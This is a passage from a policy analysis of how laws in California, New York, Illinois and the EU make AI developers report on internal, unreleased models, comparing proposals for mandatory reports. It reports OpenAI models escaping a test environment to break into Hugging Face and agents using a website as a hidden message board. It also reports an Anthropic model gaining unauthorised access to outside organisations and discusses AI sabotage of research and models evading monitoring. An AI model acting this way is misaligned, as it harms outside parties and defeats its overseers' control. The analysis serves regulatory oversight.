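The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details what to report. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission considers it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories write a framework describing in general terms how they manage serious risks. When they place a model on the market, they also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report with detailed test results and a description of the model's capabilities. They publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

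For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the general framework, because a Model Report is required only when a model is placed on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, since if building a model into an internal tool counts as placing it on the market, the company should owe a Model Report too. Until the AI Office announces which reading it will enforce, a company that would rather not describe an internal model can choose the one that requires no Model Report.

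Providers may have to report serious incidents to the AI Office even if the model is unreleased. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report them "without undue delay", and the code gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories accept the reporting duty for a model's whole lifecycle, including before release.

The laws compare as follows for a large developer.

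| Law | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Frequency | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary, with no minimum contents | Cal OES | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the company chooses | The general framework, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | A summary, plus a statement identifying the company | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | The general framework, with redactions, and a list of developers |
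| Illinois's act (from January 2027; engrossed text) | The same as California's | A summary | The state emergency agency | Every three months, or a schedule the agency accepts | The general framework and audit report, with redactions |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Placing a model on the market, which may include own use in the EU | The general framework and a detailed Model Report | The AI Office | On market placement, then after material changes | Summaries where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

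### One unreleased model under each law

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in laws like these: unclear scope, assessments that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information. A hypothetical example illustrates these gaps. A company with $5 billion in revenue finishes training a model in January, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Staff in San Francisco, New York and Dublin use it to write research code and design experiments. They fine-tune it every week on the company's latest work and never release it.

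California's law, SB 53, covers the model, but the company has to decide when it has begun to use it "extensively". Use may grow from ten engineers trying the model in January to a thousand depending on it by March. Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York explains whether the word refers to how long a company uses a model, how much it uses it or how heavily it relies on the results. This ambiguity lets the company put off the review that is supposed to come before extensive use, though SB 53 still requires it to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

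New York's law applies because some of the staff who run the model are in New York. If the company moved that work to San Francisco, the law might not cover the model at all. The Dublin staff matter in the same way for the EU. Without them, the company could argue that it had put nothing into service there, and even with them it could argue that their work was development.

Small gains from the weekly fine-tuning can also add up between summaries. If each round makes the model 2% better at research, no single round looks important, but the model is 29% better after the 13 weeks between summaries and 2.8 times as good after a year. The state laws require a company to explain when it considers a model "substantially modified", but only to decide when a released model needs a new public report. If a company never releases a model, it doesn't have to tell the regulator anything about it between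 summaries, and three months is a long time if progress has sped up as much as METR estimates it has at Anthropic.

As written, the EU's code handles gradual change better. Signatories must update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, and the code cites access to additional tools as an example. If the company let the model start training runs on its own in February, it would have good reason to send an update that month. But the company judges for itself whether a change is material, and it may believe it never owed a Model Report.

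All these regulators also depend on the company to tell them that the model exists. Cal OES has no register of developers and would hear of the model only if a summary mentioned it. New York's office would know the company's name and address. The AI Office can demand documents, but it first needs a reason to. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, because a regulator may need information to establish that a company is covered, but may be unable to demand it until it has done so. Nuclear regulators avoid the problem by stationing inspectors at power plants, and drug regulators avoid it by requiring companies to submit trial plans before testing begins.

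Of the three gaps, the lack of information matters most for secrecy, because a regulator must know the model exists before it can ask how many people use it or what has changed since the last summary. Without that knowledge, a precise definition of "extensive" use would not help the regulator.

### What California has received

A company that followed California's default schedule from January 2026 would have sent the state at least three summaries of its internal-use risks by early December. According to Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers can submit both these summaries and incident reports through the state's secure portal. The page does not list the number of filings or the companies that made them.

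SB 53 does not require the agency to publish even a count of the summaries, so outsiders cannot easily tell a company that reports fully from one that sends a single paragraph or one that has chosen to report once a year. Publishing the number of summaries and each company's chosen schedule would reveal almost nothing a rival could use.

### Reporting the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested the EU's reporting rules. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and then disclosed it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the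 attack.

OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether it had to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. He says that the model was unreleased and the test was internal, and that the Act exempts testing before market entry and requires reports from providers of models already on the market.

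But more than one model took part. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released in Europe, so OpenAI was required to report serious incidents involving it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also concludes that the incident was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

The case that OpenAI had a duty to report is considerably stronger because one of the models in the test had been released. If all of them had been unreleased, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting to the AI Office, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same. The rule is weakest for unreleased models, which often include a company's most capable models and therefore those that could do the most harm.

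The incident might not have been reportable under SB 53 either. Nobody was hurt, nobody stole a frontier model's weights, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it to California mainly if the models had deceived the company to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did file a report with the state, the public-records exemption would cover it.

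OpenAI did not formally report an episode that might have qualified for reporting in the EU. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* described how OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. The independent security researchers who made the episode public said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

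OpenAI had also not reported that its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which may be defensible because the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. The omissions are weak evidence of deliberate concealment, but they show how much a company can leave out while the definition is vague. That same week, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

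The AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office considered the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient, so it sent them requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents.

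These requests suggest that the AI Office can obtain information about internal testing once it knows what to ask about. But it knew about these incidents because the models had affected outside organisations. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, and outside researchers found the RubyGems episode. An internal model that only speeds up a company's research has no victim to report it, so the AI Office would be much less likely to hear of it.

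### The federal government's voluntary framework

The US federal government now focuses on models that companies are about to release. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release, according to DW. The administration completed a voluntary framework for these reviews by August 1 but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

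A pre-release review does not cover a model that its developer never plans to release. The framework might contain separate provisions on internal use, but state regulators, researchers and smaller competitors who have not seen it cannot check. They have to guess at what the government has already told the companies that have read it.

More than 25 organisations wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy advocacy organisation, led the effort with one other group. Rocco, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, comparing AI companies to banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The government might have good reason to keep particular tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, but that would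 not justify hiding which models the framework covers or what companies are supposed to submit.

Secrecy also makes it harder to replace the state rules with a single national one. California and New York both let their regulators accept compliance with a federal standard for reporting incidents, but the regulator must first identify a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is roughly as strict as the state's rule, or stricter. A regulator would struggle to justify choosing a document that the public cannot read. These provisions cover only incident reports, so companies would still have to send both states their summaries on internal use.

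In mid-September, the heads of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to strengthen their safety efforts after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination on better standards, Euractiv reports. An agreement among companies gives regulators no right to information about their internal models, and a company that falls behind its rivals may be tempted to abandon it.

Companies sometimes tell the federal government what their unreleased models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI told it about weaknesses their models had found in widely used cryptography before telling the public. They had strong reasons to, since the government could help protect the affected systems and the companies might have faced severe criticism for staying silent. A company that found a much cheaper way to train its next model would have no comparable reason to tell the government.

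## Proposals for what a mandatory report should contain

No law in force requires AI companies to tell regulators how much of their research is done by their own models, though that figure would help show whether the gains from internal use are compounding. Researchers, advocacy groups and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed ways to learn more. Most of them want regular reports that keep commercially sensitive details from the public, but they disagree about what the reports should measure.

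### An early call for disclosure

In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in *Time* that companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model still under development. Each company's own safety plan would determine which capabilities counted as major. Ball joined the proposal despite having opposed California's main AI safety bill that year.

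Such a rule might have shortened the months when outsiders knew little about GPT-4, but rivals would have learned of each capability when the public did. It could also miss gradual change, because AI can take over a growing share of a company's research without any single model crossing a threshold. Under most later proposals, companies would send the details to a regulator and report figures at regular intervals.

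The Commerce Department's unfinished rule of September 2024 would have required companies with nothing to report to confirm that every quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy. This simpler requirement would still be useful because it would let officials distinguish a company with no large training runs from one that had failed to file.

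### Quarterly filings on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, focuses on the automation of AI research. It covers any company that has trained or started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because this test uses spending rather than revenue, it could cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, which California's $500 million revenue test leaves out. The blueprint also defines deployment to include internal use.

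ARI singles out automated research because it can speed up every other danger, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and because people tend to oversee it less as it grows. ARI also wants the government to collect evidence on whether automation will make progress accelerate or stall. Most of that evidence now comes from internal models, which companies have an incentive to keep private.

The filings would resemble those listed companies send to the SEC. Each company would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research. The SEC's own four-day deadline does not cover technical breakthroughs.

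A company would report the share of its computing power used for work that AI did autonomously in each of four broad categories of research and development. It could add its own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. Prioritizing the computing figures is sensible because an auditor can inspect computing records, whereas METR has found that employees' estimates of AI's benefits are unreliable.

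Companies would also report how much of the AI's output people reviewed and whether that review amounted to meaningful oversight. ARI's test for this asks whether:

- people can and do step in before the AI's output enters other work
- the amount and speed of the output leave them time to assess each action
- they have the information and resources to check that the system is safe
- the review rules keep people in control of the AI's decisions.

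The test is needed because a high review rate alone is weak evidence of careful review. A company could have staff approve every change an AI makes but give them only ten seconds for each.

The filings would be confidential. Companies would publish summaries only for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish an annual report on the whole industry. With so few companies covered, even industry averages could reveal a lot about competitors. If three companies filed and the average share of autonomous work was 40%, a company whose own share was 30% could work out that the other two averaged 45%.

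ARI would never penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone. But a filing could lead to closer examination or stricter reporting duties, so a company would still have some reason to understate its automation.

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October 2026 on an ARI framework that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. The August blueprint's quarterly filings have the same purpose, so the later proposal may matter mainly for its timing. It came while a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was working out how the government should deal with AI developers.

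*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed putting such information in public securities filings. Companies, including large private ones, would have to report AI incidents promptly and describe their AI strategy, governance and risks every year. However, rivals could read these filings, and reports about what is material to investors can miss gains that a company uses to speed up its research.

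### Four measures for confidential reporting

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 metrics for tracking automated research and its effects. It suggests that governments collect four of them in confidence, perhaps combining the figures for the whole industry.

| Measure | Definition | Commercial or other sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | A survey of how AI contributed to choices such as launching a training run, and of how people oversaw it | High | Answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's role |
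| Subversion incidents | The number and severity of AI's attempts to undermine real research, such as by sabotaging an experiment | Moderate to high | The count leaves out attempts nobody detected |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to training, experiments, evaluation, internal AI use and customers | High | Companies may sort the same work differently |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research and development spending | Moderate | It can rise for reasons unrelated to automation |

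The capital share is the easiest to calculate, because companies already keep the necessary accounts:

capital share = 100 × (research computing costs ÷ total research spending).

Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on salaries and other research costs. Its capital share is 75%. If it then replaces $500 million of those salaries and other costs with computing, the share rises to 87.5%. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company began a larger training run.

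How a company divides its computing power helps distinguish these explanations. If the extra computing power goes to running AI models for the company's own staff, automation is the likely cause. If it goes to training, the company may just be building a bigger model.

Chan and colleagues warn that most of their measures record automation only after it has happened. They also point out that progress could depend on the last few tasks people still do. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a project almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI then automates half of the remaining work, the automated share rises only from 90% to 95%, but the project goes twice as fast. A regulator who looked only for large jumps in automation could miss the speedup.

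Companies have begun to publish some figures of this kind. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two leading developers made separate disclosures in the same week of September 2026 about how far AI is building its own successors. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves its work. OpenAI has published figures on the speed of its experiments and how often people have to intervene. Both companies can therefore produce such figures, but each chooses which to publish and how to define them.

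### Questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues focus on the models a company uses for privileged work. They group their questions for the company into four categories and consider what could go wrong if it answered them.

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose | Risk of disclosure | Safer way to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, and the share of internal AI use that runs on these models | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may race harder | General figures for the public, details for regulators |
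| Usage | The models' tasks, and how long they work without human direction | Rivals learn about workflows and new applications, and high autonomy attracts scrutiny | Types of task for the public, details for trusted outsiders |
| Safety measures | Monitoring systems, and how hard the company has tried to defeat them | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to avoid them | A redacted public account |
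| Governance | Forbidden uses, and roughly how many employees have access | Weak practices damage the company's reputation | A public summary and confidential reviews |

Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the questions they expect to be most useful with the least burden and risk. A company would describe its safety measures, the worrying behaviour it looks for and how it would respond. It would also say in broad terms how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, and what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews.

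A regulator would learn more about safety than about private returns from this shorter list. The comparison with public models is the most informative item about returns, since it indicates how large a lead the company is keeping to itself. But the regulator would not learn how much computing power the company had moved from customers to research.

One proposal is to require a separate report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, instead of adding a section to the documents that accompany a model's release. If reporting were tied to releases, a company might never have to report on a model it did not release, or on research that did not lead to a particular product.

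### A common report for three sets of rules

In a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Maheshwari and colleagues designed a single report that could satisfy California, New York and the EU's code of practice. The company makes a safety case, a structured argument that using the model internally is acceptably safe. It compares the model's risk with the risk from AI and other tools that are already public, so it doesn't have to show that the model poses no risk.

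The company would examine the means, motive and opportunity for a model to misbehave on its own and for an employee to steal or misuse it. For the model, for example, the company would report whether it could sabotage research undetected, whether it behaves badly when it seems to be unobserved, and what its permissions and the company's monitoring would let it do.

Evidence about means would also reveal much about private returns. This evidence includes how many of the company's real software tasks the model can complete, and how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. A company could also compare its spending on running AI for research with its researchers' pay.

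Three questions determine when to report:

1. Does the model pose more risk than any the company has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new kind of training that makes bad intentions harder to rule out.
2. If so, has something undermined the existing safety case, or is there no safety case yet? The company should then send a new or updated one within 14 days.
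3. If neither the model nor the evidence has changed that much, have three months passed since the last report? A shorter quarterly report is then due, in case many small changes have added up.

A company would also have to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain why it left out any recommended evidence. A single page asserting that the risks are low would not meet this standard, though it might satisfy California's law.

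But the standard could miss a large private return from a model that is already public. If a company did most of its research with a model it also sold, under the same safeguards and permissions, the model would probably not need a new safety case. ARI's filings would still include the computing power used for this work.

### A wait before internal research use

A report can come too late if a company has already used a new model to build a better one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined legislation that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The legislation would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Bodkin and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed a similar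 wait, together with limits on the computing power companies may use for capabilities research.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is an experiment with the same idea, but 14 days would seldom be long enough for a regulator to learn about a model from a quarterly report. If companies filed every 90 days and finished models at random times, a filing date would fall within the wait only about 16% of the time (14 ÷ 90). A 60-day wait would raise that to 67%, and with a 90-day wait every model would appear in a report before the wait ended. A shorter wait could still work if companies had to report each new model as soon as they finished training it.

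Waiting also delays the company's private return. If using a new model for research is worth $100 million a month, a 75-day wait costs about $250 million. A company that waits alone also risks losing its lead, whereas a law that applied to all its rivals would have much less effect on who was ahead. This may be one reason Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

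Such a law might also delay release unless the wait covered rivals' use, because a company would hardly want to release a model that rivals could use for research while the company itself could not. Companies might also split a big improvement into steps too small to count as "much stronger".

The AI Futures Project has proposed abolishing most research secrecy. In its *Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, nearly anything one AI researcher could see would be open to everyone, including training code and model designs, and anyone could run any experiment that an AI researcher could. Companies would have almost no exclusivity to protect by concealing a capability, but they would also have less reason to pay for the research. The plan depends on an arms control agreement, so one country's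 regulator could not adopt it just by revising its reporting requirements.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had not enacted any of these reporting proposals by early December 2026. The three leading bills go well beyond disclosure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a Commerce Department regulator to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

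| Bill | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Reach over internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Depends on which models the regulator may evaluate and block |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Introduced | The licence applies before release, so it would not by itself cover a model the company never releases |
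| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Revised version | Depends on which models the regulator may evaluate and block |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills, so the details could change considerably.

Other proposals rely on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* describes a measure under which the FTC would work with other agencies to set disclosure requirements for the largest models. The FTC mainly protects consumers and competition, so its rules would more naturally cover products than models no customer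 can use. A bill would need to mention internal use explicitly to make clear that it covers those models too.

In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations called for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". In November, the Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposed a special committee of both houses to address automated AI research.

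Regulators may get some of this information without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will influence AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### A sample quarterly report

To make the proposals easier to compare, the table combines measures from several of them for a hypothetical company, Larkmoor, which sells one AI model and uses a stronger, unreleased one for its own research. All the figures are invented.

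| Item | Last quarter | This quarter | What a regulator would learn | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | 68% | 75% | Spending is shifting from people to computing | How heavily Larkmoor is investing in computing |
| Share of all computing that runs AI for staff | 8% | 15% | Research depends much more on AI | Larkmoor finds this use of its chips worthwhile |
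| Share of all computing that serves customers | 27% | 20% | Research may be displacing sales | Larkmoor may be short of chips, so its customers may be easier to win |
| Share of research computing for autonomous work | 22% | 40% | AI is running far more of the research by itself | Autonomous research seems to work and may be worth copying |
| AI-written changes to training code that a person reviewed | 55% of 8,000 | 30% of 20,000 | Oversight is falling behind | How fast Larkmoor is changing its code |
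| Major training decisions that followed AI advice without significant changes | 2 of 10 | 7 of 12 | AI has more influence over future models | How many major decisions Larkmoor is making |
| Known attempts by AI to subvert research | 1 | 3 | Misbehaviour is increasing, or detection is improving | A possible weakness in Larkmoor's model |
| Real engineering tasks solved by the internal model, compared with the public one | 50% against 45% | 70% against 45% | The unreleased model is pulling ahead | The size of Larkmoor's hidden lead |

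A regulator needs totals as well as percentages for human review. Larkmoor's staff reviewed 6,000 changes this quarter, up from 4,400, but the number of unreviewed changes rose from 3,600 to 14,000. Telling the same staff to work harder would not be enough, so Larkmoor might need better tools for checking code or a limit on how much its AI can change.

Some figures are also more informative together. Suppose Larkmoor spent $2.4 billion on research this quarter. A capital share of 75% means $1.8 billion went on computing. Customers used 20% of its computing power, so the $1.8 billion paid for the other 80%, and all its computing cost $2.25 billion. Running AI for its own staff took 15% of that total, or about $340 million. If it spent $2 billion on research last quarter, the same calculation for that quarter gives about $150 million.

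Larkmoor presumably expects this work to be worth at least what it costs, so the regulator has a rough minimum for the private return. If Larkmoor pays its researchers about $400 million a quarter, its spending on AI has risen from well under half of that amount to nearly all of it. A rival could do this calculation too if Larkmoor were listed and published its total research spending, so a regulator deciding what to publish should consider which figures a rival could combine.

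The timing of reports also matters. Suppose most of the increase in autonomous work came in the fifth week of the quarter, when Larkmoor began letting its AI start experiments without approval. ARI's rules would require Larkmoor to file within four business days if the change was material. Maheshwari and colleagues' standard would give it 14 days to revise its safety case if the change had undermined that case. If the regulator received only quarterly reports, it would not learn of the change for at least eight more weeks.

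The figures on human review would be among the easiest to publish, because they reveal a lot about safety and give rivals fairly little to copy. The division of computing power and the hidden lead are much more useful to competitors, so they should usually go only to the regulator. A company might still find the review figures embarrassing, but that is a different objection from losing a trade secret.

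### The burden of reporting

The effort needed to produce such a report depends on which figures it contains. Chan and colleagues expect the capital share to be easy to calculate and think companies already track computing closely for planning and cost control. Detecting attempts at subversion is much harder and could take a lot of engineering and computing power. But a company that lets AI change its training code needs some way to notice sabotage whether or not it has to file a report.

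Maheshwari and colleagues would let companies reuse recent tests and largely repeat the previous safety case if little had changed. Using one report for several regulators would also save work. ARI would exempt smaller companies, but a $5 million reporting programme would still equal 5% of training costs for a company at the $100 million threshold.

Deciding how often a company must file is harder. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that significant changes may be frequent and that companies might rush their reports as a result. If Larkmoor fine-tuned its model every week and had to file for each new version, the regulator would receive 13 reports a quarter and might overlook the important one. A rule could instead require an early filing when a specified figure changed by a set amount, such as ten percentage points in the share of autonomous work, and leave smaller changes for the quarterly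 report.

### Measures without a danger level

Bodkin and colleagues object that measures of automation do not show when a company should stop. A company might report that AI does 40% of its research autonomously, for example, but the figure does not show whether that is too much. They note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published figures would trigger limits.

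One proposal would add "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors select an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the team would have to pause the work and any release that depended on it until the team fixed the problem. A failed audit would give the regulator a clear reason to act. But a team might understand a dangerous change, so the audits could not replace information about what the company's models can do.

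Reported numbers can also become worse measures once companies have a reason to improve them. Larkmoor could raise its review rate from 30% to 100% by having staff glance at every change. It could make its share of autonomous work look smaller by having a person click "approve" before each experiment. ARI's test of meaningful oversight is meant to prevent this, but someone would still have to judge whether a review was meaningful.

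These are good reasons not to attach automatic penalties to the first set of figures, but weaker reasons not to collect any, because a regulator needs several quarters of data from several companies to learn what is normal. ARI's proposal puts only the broad categories in the statute and leaves the exact measurements to later rules, which leaves room for correction. If automated research turned out to be less dangerous or less effective than people feared, reporting could also provide evidence that stricter rules were unnecessary.

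### Regulatory capture

Critics also worry that the largest AI companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December 2026 Axios article. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules in June, in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Anthropic and Google have published blueprints too.

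The objection is more serious for a licence than for a report. An established company could benefit from a licensing rule that kept a new competitor off the market, but it would gain little from making that competitor file a form, particularly if the reporting rule exempted small companies. Amodei's waiting period would mostly slow the leaders if it applied only to models much stronger than any already in use, but it could also stop a smaller company from catching up if it applied to any model much stronger than the company's own last one.

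ARI would let companies advise on safety standards but not write them. Regulatory capture could still happen more gradually, since officials who learned about AI mostly from a few companies' confidential filings might come to see the risks as those companies do. One reason to publish more than an industry average is that public summaries would let independent researchers challenge the regulator's conclusions.

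A government could also misuse confidential reports to favour one company, demand access to a powerful unreleased model or block a model for political reasons. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, argues that early measures should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, but it still wants Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research.

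Separating the power to receive reports from the power to halt research would reduce this danger, though it would also slow the response to an emergency. ARI's compromise is to let named senior officials issue emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The court could uphold an order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A quarterly report showing only that a company's AI had doubled the speed of its research would probably not be enough.

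## Whether companies would report truthfully, and how regulators could check

A regulator that asks for figures like Larkmoor's can rely on them only if honest reporting is in the company's interest or someone else can check the figures. The largest fines in California and New York are tiny compared with what a few months' lead could be worth. EU fines can be much larger, but they deter a company only if it expects regulators to find out what it has hidden.

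### Fines and the chance of detection

Let *G* be what a company gains by hiding a capability it has to report, *F* the fine, and *p* the chance that a regulator discovers the violation and proves it. Honest reporting pays when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

The detection rate therefore has to exceed *G*/*F*. If *G*/*F* is more than 100%, the company profits from hiding the capability even when regulators are certain to find out.

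In the earlier examples, exclusivity was worth $100 million a month, so a three-month lead would be worth $300 million. These figures are invented, but $300 million is only 0.02% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation in November 2026.

The California Legislature capped fines at $1 million per violation. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's original caps were ten times as high, but the state lowered them before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

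The maximum EU fine depends on revenue, so it can change quickly for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's annual revenue would be $5.6 billion at its third-quarter 2025 rate and $68 billion at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

| Law | Largest fine | Detection rate needed to outweigh a $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 30,000% |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 30,000% |
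| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 10,000% |
| RAISE Act before the amendment, later violations | $30 million | 1,000% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $5.6 billion | $168 million | 179% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 15% |

The state fines could not deter such a company even if regulators caught it every time. If each misleading summary counted as a separate violation, a company that sent one to each state every quarter for a year would still face at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York.

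The EU fine could deter a large company, but it depends on the previous year's turnover, so it is weakest against a company that is growing fast. A lead may also be worth more to a bigger company. If the lead were worth $1.5 billion, the 15% in the last row would become 74%. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of the violation, so most companies would expect to pay less than the maximum.

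Under the state laws, regulators usually can't fine a company for keeping quiet about faster research, because doing so breaks no rule. SB 53's fines also apply only to large developers, so a company like Safe Superintelligence would face no civil penalty under the law for failing to report a critical safety incident.

### Lawsuits, lost sales and reputation

A company caught misreporting may lose much more than the fine. If *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the fine, *X* the other losses and *G* the gain from misreporting, the company can expect to do better by reporting truthfully when *p* × (*F* + *X*) > *G*. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine and the other losses together would have to exceed $1.5 billion to outweigh a $300 million gain.

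OpenAI may face losses like these over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information in September, and the state sued in November. The attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from those he considers risky, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

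Making a company surrender its profits is a weak deterrent by itself. A company with a 20% chance of being caught and having to give back $300 million would still keep $240 million on average. At those odds, a court would have to take about five times the gain to make hiding the capability unprofitable.

Kwon and Casper mention a stronger penalty, restricting a company's releases until it shows that its internal use complies with the rules. If a regulator went further and suspended all sales for 30 days, Anthropic would lose about $5.5 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate of about $185 million a day. A 5% to 6% chance of that loss would roughly cancel a $300 million gain, though the lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue. A regulator might hesitate to cut off so many customers, and the threat would not deter a company with no products. Kwon and Casper also mention personal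 liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, which could deter people at a company of any size.

Concern for reputation probably gives companies a stronger reason to disclose dangers than to disclose gains. Banks and government agencies might cancel contracts with a developer that covered up a break-in by its own models. But if investors learned that a company had secretly doubled the speed of its research, its share price might well go up.

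### Complying without revealing much

A company that wants to keep a capability secret may not have to lie. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a company can comply with that rule and still tell the regulator very little.

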